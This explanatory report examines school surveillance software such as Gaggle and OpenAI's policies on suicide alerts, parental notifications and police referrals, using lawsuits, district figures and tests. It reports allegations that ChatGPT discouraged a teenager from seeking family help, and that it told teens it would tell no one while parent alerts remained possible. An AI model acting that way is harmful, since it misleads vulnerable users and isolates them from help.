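Gaggle scans what pupils write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and what they do on their own devices while logged in to a school account. The Orange County school district in Florida (OCPS) says Gaggle monitors school email, chat, files and documents, as well as email notifications from social networks that pupils join with a school email address.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to schools. Twelve said they monitored pupils around the clock, wherever they were. Five covered at least some activity on pupils' own computers and phones, and four gave individual pupils a "wellness" or "risk" score. Only six said that people reviewed the software's flags. The study counted Gaggle among the other eight, but Gaggle describes a review team elsewhere, so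 the websites are an imperfect guide to practice. The study also suggests that the software monitors poorer pupils more closely, because a child whose only computer belongs to the school uses it for everything.

Some products capture words that a pupil never sends. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a pupil at Marana High School in Arizona who was at home, drafting an email about a bad grade on a school laptop. He typed and deleted several jokes, including one threatening to shoot up the school unless he got a better grade, which he read aloud to his mother. Within an hour the principal phoned her to say that the school's technology had caught her son making a threat, and the school suspended him. His family sued, and as of September 2026 the case was before a state court. The same software will also record a sentence about suicide that a pupil types and then deletes.

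### Why pupils cannot opt out

Marana's students may decline the school's laptop, but they must open a school-managed Google account, and the district monitors their online activity with three products. In Owasso, Oklahoma, Tim Reiland learned that the district used Gaggle only after asking whether his daughter could use her own laptop instead of the school's, which the district didn't allow. Other parents don't know there is monitoring to refuse. Katy Pearce, a University of Washington professor who studies technology in authoritarian states, signed Seattle's form for a school laptop and doesn't remember reading about Securly.

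Federal privacy law does little to prevent this monitoring. O'Daffer and colleagues note that the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets schools give identifiable data about pupils to contractors that carry out school functions. Pupils have to attend school and hand in homework, so they cannot avoid monitoring as easily as Twitter users who objected to Samaritans Radar, who could join the opt-out list or leave Twitter.

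Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, says that pupils can't have open, free expression on a school's computers because the school will be held liable if something goes wrong. Employers tell their staff much the same, but the rule is harder on a 14-year-old who has no other computer and wants to look up something embarrassing at night.

### From a flag to an alert

When Gaggle's algorithm finds possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. The reviewers alert the school if they think the matter may be serious, and phone school officials if the danger seems imminent. In the rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police for a welfare check. Gaggle and Netsweeper were the only companies in O'Daffer's study that said they contact the police themselves. Usually the school decides whether to involve the police, but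 *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that some systems can notify school officials and the police at once.

According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), the company's software analysed nearly 6.9 billion items in the 2024–25 school year. Reviewers read more than 8.7 million of them, about one in 800, and sent schools 482,203 incidents. If each incident came from a single item, the reviewers cleared about 94% of what the software flagged. Gaggle covers 6 million pupils, and its reviewers averaged about 24,000 items a day, so the large review workload in the example of the imaginary platform was realistic.

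### What the districts' figures reveal

Companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public knows only what a few districts have recorded. The figures below come from Lurye and from Bryan and Lurye.

| District | Period | Alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | ten months | over 1,200 | schools judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that concerned homework |
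| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | nearly 2,200 pupils had at least one | not given |
| Polk County, Florida | four years | nearly 500 | 72 involuntary examinations |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | close to 1,000, including 281 for suicide | not given |

In Lawrence, Gaggle's reviewers presumably made the same mistake as the software when they passed on the 200 homework alerts. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in 2024, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity and deleted them from the pupils' accounts, but pupils who had copies on their own devices proved it wrong. The district later adjusted the settings. Human review failed with worse results in Baltimore County in 2025, when armed police responded to a crisp packet that a camera system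 had mistaken for a gun.

Gaggle's positive predictive value in Lawrence, a little over a third, covers alerts about drugs, harassment, nudity and violence as well as suicide, so an alert that the school took seriously may have been about alcohol. The label "non-issue" is also an official's opinion. A pupil who insists that a poem was just a poem may be telling the truth or may be frightened of what happens next. Schools may also have recorded some alerts as real because a counsellor found a different problem when talking to the pupil.

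In Vancouver, a tenth of the district's pupils had an alert in a year, which is a high share. At its arts school the share was about one in four, possibly because pupils there write more stories and poems. One of them, Bryn Foster, went to the principal's office because of a short story with a mildly violent scene. A tenth is also the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had serious thoughts of suicide in SAMHSA's survey, but the match is a coincidence and isn't evidence that the alerts are accurate. The flagged pupils include young children and pupils flagged for bullying or violence, and the software could have flagged mostly different pupils from those who had suicidal thoughts.

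Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, far more than Vancouver, yet it reported only about 125 alerts a year. Relative to enrolment, Vancouver flagged about 80 times as many pupils. Differences in wellbeing between children in Florida and Washington State can't explain a gap that large. The Polk number comes from officers' remarks at school board meetings, and it probably counts only the alerts that reached the district's school safety programme. If so, the 72 examinations are about one in seven of the cases that officers handled, and a smaller share of all the pupils whom Gaggle flagged.

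Those examinations took place under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities require a psychiatric evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. School software can therefore lead to involuntary hospitalisation about 18 times a year in one district. The figure doesn't show how many of the 72 children were in danger, because the purpose of the examination is to find that out. The district did not comment to Lurye. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group, told her that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Boyd gave no figures, but studies of adults also find that forced hospitalisation can do harm.

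None of the four districts counted the pupils the software missed, so nobody can calculate its sensitivity. An anonymous counsellor in Vancouver called Gaggle "good for catching suicide and self-harm" but said that pupils find a way around it once they know they are being flagged. The software may therefore find fewer pupils in danger over time without any change in the number of alerts.

### Threats, and laws that require a call to the police

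The same software also looks for threats against others, and police get involved sooner in those cases. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing all Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her parents from speaking to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

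A Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Patterson said that the school had not used Gaggle as intended, and that he wished it had treated the remark as a "teachable moment". The law leaves schools little room to do that. Teachers, who see the child every day and are best placed to recognise a bad joke, lose the power to clear a false alarm, and the threshold for calling the police falls close to zero.

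In *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that schools have only very limited authority to punish what pupils say off campus. Dunn thinks this gives the Marana family a strong case. The ruling is less help to a pupil whose deleted sentence was about suicide, because a school that reads the sentence and sends for a counsellor isn't punishing the pupil, even if the pupil feels punished.

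### The schools' case

Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if all of these came from the same ten months as the 1,200 alerts, they would be only a few per cent of the total. But a school might reasonably accept many wasted conversations to find a few dozen children in serious danger. Anne Costello, a school board member, defended the software as a trade "for the greater good".

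Supporters also argue that a false alarm in a school does little harm and may do some good. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said alerts give her a chance to meet pupils she may not know. The anonymous counsellor receives three or four alerts a month, and the district contacts parents immediately in about half of these cases. Families often had no idea anything was wrong. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent near Seattle, described a middle-school pupil, possibly a victim of trafficking, who knew that staff read what pupils wrote and so used Gaggle to ask for help.

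These are good arguments for a mild response, such as a talk with a counsellor. By the threshold rule, if a needless talk does a fiftieth as much harm as a needed one does good, talking to every flagged student is worthwhile when more than about 2% of alerts are right. That may well be true of Lawrence's alerts. The arguments don't justify the 72 examinations in Polk County, because a mistaken examination does far more harm than a needless talk.

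The alerts also depend on a counsellor being available. Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, or about five dollars a pupil each year. Bryan and Lurye estimate that this is about as much as one extra counsellor would cost. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote a 2023 RAND Corporation report on such software, told them that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

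### Did Gaggle save 5,790 lives?

In *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students*, Gaggle estimates that its most urgent alerts saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023. The company issued 98,611 of these alerts, each meant to signal an imminent threat, and 43,579 of them concerned suicide or self-harm. If all the lives saved were potential suicides, Gaggle counted one life saved for about every eight suicide or self-harm alerts.

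In the summer of 2016, the Gaggle team that reviews pupils' writing began counting the lives it saved, and by April it had counted 122 for that school year (Yoegel, 2017, *Saving Students' Lives*). As with the Tree Hole volunteers, the people who raised the alarm also judged whether it had worked. For 2019–20 Gaggle claimed to have saved 927 lives, and described these pupils as "planning or actually attempting suicide". A pupil who had only made a plan could therefore count as a life saved, although in SAMHSA's survey nearly twice as many teenagers had made a plan as had attempted suicide.

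The total, about 1,160 lives a year, is also too large to be true. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 was 11 per 100,000 in 2021, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At that rate, there would be about 660 suicides a year among 6 million pupils, which is a generous estimate of how many Gaggle covered throughout those five years. Schoolchildren are younger than that age group as a whole, and their rate is lower. Gaggle thus claims to have prevented nearly twice as many deaths as would be expected without it.

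The same figures give a rough estimate of how many deaths the alerts could have prevented. In SAMHSA's survey, 2.9% of teenagers reported an attempt, and 11 in 100,000 young people die by suicide, so there are about 260 reported attempts for each death. If Gaggle had interrupted 5,790 attempts of average danger, it would have prevented about 22 deaths. The attempts behind its most urgent alerts were probably more dangerous than average, so the true number could be several times higher. Preventing even 22 deaths would be worth a good deal, and stopping an attempt also spares the child injury and the family distress. But the company's number is too high by a factor of at least ten, and probably much more.

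Independent evidence would settle the matter better than arithmetic, and there is hardly any. The RAND report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and said that no research had comprehensively examined how these programmes affect youth suicide prevention. Bryan and Lurye, two years later, found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence, and O'Daffer and colleagues also complain of a dearth of studies. (They cite research that found cameras and guards ineffective against school violence, but that is weak evidence about software that reads essays.)

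Because about 1,500 districts adopted Gaggle in different years, researchers could run a much better study, comparing hospital-treated self-harm among pupils before and after each district adopted it, with districts that had not yet done so as the control. If Gaggle's claimed effect were real, it would be obvious, because suicide would have almost disappeared from the schools that bought the software.

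### Exposed pupils and silent ones

When reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records of what Gaggle had flagged, the district accidentally gave them almost 3,500 unredacted documents, because nobody realised that the links to Gaggle's screenshots had no password. The pupils had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders. Gaggle has since limited the time that anyone with a link can open a screenshot to 72 hours. It says it can't close the links sooner because emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly.

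At least six of the screenshots potentially revealed to school staff that a pupil was gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. No rate can be calculated because nobody knows how many of the flagged pupils were LGBTQ or how many had already told the school. LGBTQ pupils are more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts and to look for support online, so software that searches for distress is likely to flag them more often. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. A Durham teacher had promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle, which reported what one pupil had disclosed. Surveys found that most Durham staff thought the software helpful, but in 2023 the board voted to stop using it.

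The danger of a disclosure depends on what the school does with it. Owasso had 168 harassment alerts in 2023–24. That school year Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying, and federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. One death can't show whether the software works, but the district did not fail to act for lack of information, because families had reported the harassment directly.

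Reiland's daughter Zoe stopped using her school laptop to search for anything personal, even questions about her periods, because she didn't want the office to call her in. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Her account and the Vancouver counsellor's remark about workarounds are evidence that some pupils hide things, but they don't show how many do or whether those pupils are the ones in danger. O'Daffer and colleagues cite surveys in which most parents and teachers supported monitoring for risk of harm, while pupils were divided. The pupil who used Gaggle to ask for help shows that monitoring can also prompt a disclosure, at least from a child who knows and trusts the person reading.

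### The Lawrence lawsuit

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using the monitoring software Gaggle in November 2023. Editors of the high-school newspaper, The Budget, objected that it could scan their confidential reporting, and in 2024 administrators agreed to exempt them. The students say the exemption never took effect. In August 2025 nine current and former students sued in federal court, alleging violations of the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

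The complaint, described in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, calls the monitoring a dragnet that searches every pupil without suspicion. More important for suicide prevention, it alleges that when pupils used school accounts to ask for help with their mental health, Gaggle often intercepted the messages before they reached the teacher, counsellor or parent. If that is true, the software sometimes blocked the disclosures it was supposed to encourage. No court has tested the allegation yet.

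In its defence, the Lawrence school district argues that pupils have no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school owns, and that the Children's Internet Protection Act permits the monitoring and may require it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. The Act does require schools to filter the web, but O'Daffer and colleagues distinguish filtering, which blocks a page, from monitoring, which ties a pupil's words to a name and reports them.

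The district also argues that it did not restrict speech, because pupils were free to write in Microsoft 365, which the school provides and does not monitor. This weakens its safety case for monitoring, since a pupil who wants to hide suicidal thoughts can write there instead, while the software still scans the essays of pupils who don't switch.

By autumn 2025 the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a board vote. The change became public when the district's lawyers cited it as a reason to dismiss a lawsuit over the monitoring. Student journalists requested the contracts and emails under the Kansas Open Records Act, and waited months. In April 2026 the judge, Kathryn Vratil, ruled that the district had broken that law. She also removed the school board and two administrators from the case, and dismissed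 graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring because it no longer affects them. But she let the constitutional claims against the district go ahead. According to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*, she wrote that apart from changing vendor the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior".

The superintendent testified that the district delayed releasing the records partly out of concern for pupils' privacy. In June Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*). In July she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees and costs. These rulings concern public records, and Vratil has not decided whether a school may lawfully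 read everything its pupils write. Schneider (2026) reported in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* at the end of September that the case was still heading for a jury trial, which is scheduled to begin on 4 January 2027.

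## ChatGPT and other chatbots, 2025 and 2026

A school that finds a worrying sentence knows which pupil wrote it and can call that pupil out of class, but a chatbot company may hold months of a person's most private thoughts without knowing whom to tell. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, spent 2025 and 2026 deciding what to do when users talk about suicide. It announced that it might call the authorities about teenagers, but the alerts it has built go to a parent or a friend, and only if the user has already agreed to be linked to that person.

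### Police for threats to others, but not for self-harm

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide in April after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and did not intervene, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint from the New York Times, reports that the company's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm. If both accounts are right, the system flagged self-harm messages that no one was assigned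 to review.

OpenAI set out its policy on 26 August, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). When its software detected a user planning to harm somebody else, a small team read the conversation. The team could ban the account, and might tell the police if it judged the threat serious and imminent. A user who talked about suicide got sympathetic replies and a helpline number. OpenAI did not refer these cases to the police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

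The distinction between violent and suicidal users is better justified by what police visits achieve, though OpenAI did not make that argument. A violent user endangers somebody who has had no say in the matter, and the police can warn the target or seize a weapon. Officers who visit a suicidal person have less to offer. Privacy alone doesn't explain the distinction, since a confession of violent plans is just as private.

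The policy relied on the chatbot's replies to keep the user safe, and OpenAI admitted that these could fail. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. The company also said that its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that a new model had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. In a set of deliberately difficult conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 77% for the previous model. However, the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a reply is satisfactory is partly a matter of opinion.

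### How Altman reached 1,500 deaths a week

In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Tucker Carlson that perhaps 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT and then killed themselves. He reasoned that about 15,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week and that a tenth of them might be ChatGPT users (Fortune, 2025).

The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 suicides a year works out at about 13,800 a week. ChatGPT had about 700 million users at the time, or 8.5% of the world's population, so the estimate of weekly suicides among its users falls to about 1,200. With the billion weekly users that OpenAI claimed a year later, it rises to about 1,700. The estimate doesn't draw on the company's records of conversations, and it grows with the number of users, however well or badly the chatbot treats them.

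Altman's figure also depends on assuming that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and that all those who died had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts. The true rate among users could be higher or lower. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, because many people who die by suicide have told nobody. In the clinical research Blum and colleagues cite, 40% had expressed suicidal thoughts. If the same share had confided in ChatGPT, Altman's figure would fall to 600. People may be franker with a chatbot than with a doctor, but nobody has measured by how much.

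The following month OpenAI estimated from real conversations that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies that rate to 900 million users, which gives more than 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can change the estimate considerably.

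Together, the two estimates show why sending help is difficult. If Altman's 1,500 is right and all of those people were among the 1.35 million, about one in 900 of the people showing explicit signs would die that week. At 10 to 20 attempts for every death, between 1% and 2% would attempt suicide. Both shares would be lower if some of the people in danger had said nothing. Even if a needless police visit did only a twentieth as much harm as a needed one did good, the threshold rule would require a risk of 4.8%, so visiting everyone in the group would fail it. OpenAI could instead pick out the gravest conversations, but it has published no evidence of how well it can do that.

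### Calling the authorities about teenagers

In the same interview, Altman said it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when young people talked seriously about suicide and OpenAI could not reach their parents, according to Fox News. He called this a possible change, not a final position. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports that he did not know which authorities the company would contact or what information it might share to help them find the person.

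Within days, on 16 September, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI intended to act on the idea. If a user under 18 had suicidal ideation, it would try to contact the parents, and if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. OpenAI's companion post, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), was more cautious. It said the company would alert parents when a teenager was in acute distress and "may involve law enforcement" in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent.

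The two posts give very different thresholds for contacting a parent. About one in ten American teenagers has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a rule triggered by suicidal ideation would alert far more families than one triggered by acute distress.

Altman also argued in the post that conversations with an AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. But doctors may break confidentiality when a patient is in danger, so someone could accept the comparison and still support police calls.

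The September plan also depended on knowing which users were under 18. OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as conversation topics and hours of use, and applies the under-18 rules if it is unsure. An adult mistaken for a teenager would therefore come under a rule that could lead to a call to the police. Such an adult would probably have no parent's account linked, so the first step, contacting a parent, would fail. Adults can leave the teenage settings by proving their age, but someone in crisis is unlikely to have done so.

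When OpenAI launched parental alerts on 29 September, it said it was still working out when and how to contact emergency services. In an October leaflet, *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), it promised to share only what parents "or emergency responders" needed to protect a teenager. But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the following April, mentions notifying the police only when a user may harm others. For users at risk of harming themselves, it describes helplines, encouragement to talk to somebody, advice to seek emergency help and, for teenagers, possible alerts to parents.

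### Alerts to a parent or a chosen friend

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system that alerts parents when a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. Software looks for possible signs, and a small trained team reviews what it finds. If the team sees signs of acute distress, the parent receives an email, a text message and a phone notification. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but judged this better than staying silent.

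Trusted Contact, a similar feature for adults, followed in May 2026. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. When ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, it also suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. The notice sent to the contact links to advice on how to talk about self-harm.

Nobody receives a transcript, but the people involved can refuse at different points.

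| Response | Who must agree beforehand | Who can stop it later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT suggests a helpline | nobody | the user can ignore it |
| Alert to a parent | the parent and the teenager | the teenager, by unlinking the accounts, which the parent is told about; the parent, by turning alerts off |
| Alert to a Trusted Contact | the user and the contact | the user or the contact, by withdrawing |
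| Report to the police about danger to others | nobody | nobody |

Samaritans Radar sent alerts about people who had never heard of it. OpenAI avoided that mistake by sending alerts only where someone has set them up, which leaves out everyone else. Parents get no alerts about a teenager whose account they haven't linked to their own. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American charity Common Sense Media, doubts that many parents will link accounts. It wrote in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that parental controls on social media had not helped most families, because people did not understand or adopt them.

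A parent can also be the wrong person to tell, as in the Durham case, where a Gaggle alert outed a pupil at home. Teenagers can refuse the link, which gives them some protection. But a teenager who accepted it at 13 may not want to unlink at 15 if that would prompt questions at home.

### Tests in which parents heard nothing

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and extended the parental alerts to eating disorders. The institute tested whether the alerts arrived, and published the results in October as *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

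In one test, the researchers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges, but none produced an alert.

Alerts did arrive in the institute's broader tests, which ran for weeks.

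| Test on a linked account for a 13-year-old | Prompts | Prompts that psychiatrists said warranted crisis help | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2026, before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | three hours; three days |
| August to September 2026, after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | both within an hour |

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) led with the second row of the table. The ratio makes the system look worse than the test shows, because the prompts came from one account and a parent doesn't need 251 alerts about the same child. Counting accounts is more informative. Both accounts in the table produced at least one alert, while none of the new accounts did. However, the alerts did not give the time of the conversation, and the company sent no more as the crisis conversations continued, so a parent could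 easily have mistaken a continuing danger for a single bad evening.

The institute infers that alerts depend on an accumulated history of sensitive conversations and not on the severity of what a teenager says. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time would be as unprotected as the new accounts. The inference is plausible, because OpenAI says it watches for warning signs that emerge over time, and since May 2026 ChatGPT has been able to carry short notes on such signs from one conversation to the next. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these notes as a way to improve replies and does not connect them with alerts.

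The new accounts differed from the others in more than their history. They were free, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid, and they had been linked to a parent only recently. OpenAI told the institute after the tests that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. A representative told Tech Times UK that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity, so that it doesn't connect a child to a stranger. The institute checked its records and found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. The accounts linked for longer are the stronger evidence against OpenAI, but the institute doesn't say how many there were.

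When no alert is sent, outside testers cannot tell whether the classifier missed the conversations or a reviewer read them and decided against one.

One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old, lived with an abusive father and said that he would hurt her if he found out. The institute counted the missing alert in her case as a failure, like the others, but a careful reviewer might have withheld it and looked for another way to help. The tests also did not count alerts about teenagers who were fine, so a system that reported every sad remark to parents would have scored better. The results therefore provide some evidence about sensitivity but none about PPV, and OpenAI publishes neither figure.

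The institute compared ChatGPT with AI mental-health apps made for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. It accepted that a product used worldwide might need a different method, but considered even 15 minutes of explicit conversation without an alert too long.

OpenAI rejects the findings more generally. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The institute had also found that ChatGPT failed to suggest professional help in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it. OpenAI replied that its own larger data showed more helpline messages reaching under-18s over the same period. That could be true even if ChatGPT still missed a quarter of cases. (The institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it tests, as it discloses in *ChatGPT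 for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026).)

Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, raised a different problem in an interview quoted by Tech Times UK. ChatGPT would assure a teenager that it would not tell anybody about the conversation. The assurance was correct in those tests, but on a linked account OpenAI might well alert a parent. An adult with a Trusted Contact gets a warning before the contact is alerted. A teenager who is promised secrecy and then finds that a parent has been alerted has good reason not to confide in a chatbot again, or perhaps in anybody.

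### Looking for the Trusted Contact setting

Trusted Contact can work only for people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes how a reporter looked for the setting in September 2026. She was a regular user but had never received a notice about it, nor had her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When they asked the chatbot by voice, it first suggested that they might be thinking of another app.

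Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said that the feature didn't yet work with voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a user who types about suicidal thoughts and seems very distressed. She reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

The setting works only if another person accepts an invitation, so a crisis is a bad time to learn about it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would offer it to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they would be harder for somebody who was very upset. In focus groups held by her organisation, people who live with suicidal thoughts had asked for something like this that they could arrange while thinking clearly.

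These are people who already attend peer support groups. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant. They often believe that they are a burden to others, so naming somebody who would want to know may seem pointless to them. Asking every new user to name a contact or decline would reach some of them before they felt that way. OpenAI would have to add one screen to sign-up, and the share of users who accepted would be worth publishing.

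### The people who read flagged chats

OpenAI aims to review possible alerts in under an hour. Yet the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. One member used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Spending five minutes on each of the 1.35 million people a week who show explicit signs of planning or intent would take reviewers 112,500 hours, the work of about 2,800 full-time staff. OpenAI needs to review far fewer people because only users with a linked parent or a Trusted Contact can generate an alert. If the company considered police visits for all users, that limit would disappear, and it would have to hire thousands of reviewers or let the software discard nearly all the cases unread.

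Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people also read ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information. Users who object to strangers reading about their suicidal thoughts may object whether the purpose is safety or model improvement. This makes it hard for OpenAI to persuade them that safety review is a narrow exception to privacy.

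### What happened with threats to others

OpenAI's handling of conversations about violence suggests what police referrals for self-harm might look like. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. It had considered going to the police but decided that the case did not meet its standard of an imminent and credible threat. When this became public after the killings, Canadian ministers summoned the company to explain its decision.

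In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police, but by April 2026 it wrote that it does notify them. It also described its criteria as flexible, because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, the means or the time.

The pressure on a company like OpenAI is almost entirely to report more users, because a missed killer makes headlines around the world and the public rarely hears about a person whom police question for nothing. OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge case may well have been a mistake that a reasonable reviewer could have avoided. But the case doesn't show how many other people OpenAI banned for similar conversations who then did nothing, and the company would need that number to set a threshold for alerting police.

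On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and wrote that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters, no list of countries, and no count of arrests, charges or people who turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of this information.

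As evidence, the company linked to two news reports. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of discussing over two months how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

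The referral may have saved a child, or it may have led to a man being locked up for two months over words he would never have acted on. OpenAI presented the case as a success before a court had decided it. The lawyer's complaint also applies to remarks about suicide, which can look much more serious without the question that prompted them.

Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week. If OpenAI sent the police to even 1% of the people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would make about 13,500 referrals a week, nearly 900 times as many.

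### California requires a helpline, not a police call

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, is much milder. Operators must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and it must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a helpline. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. The law does not require operators to tell the police or a relative.

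These reports will count messages shown on a screen, but not whether anyone called the helpline or whether it helped. A company could raise its total by showing the helpline number to everyone who mentions a sad film, just as Facebook's count of wellness checks could grow without any more people being in danger.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the duty to act

The strongest argument for requiring more comes from the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst who died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression. According to NPR, her parents, best friend and therapist did not know that she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, her best friend asked to look at her laptop and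 found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with it.

Unlike most people in danger, Rottenberg had left a long written record of her state of mind with a company. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, is campaigning for changes in the industry and has chosen not to sue. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. ChatGPT did not encourage Rottenberg to kill herself, and it recommended the 988 helpline, though nobody knows whether she called. But Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that it did not alert anyone to the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do. Therapists' legal duties vary between American states, but therapists can generally break confidentiality to protect a patient's life. Wilcox told NPR that somebody who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess the risk and get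 them to care, and that chatbots don't make this connection.

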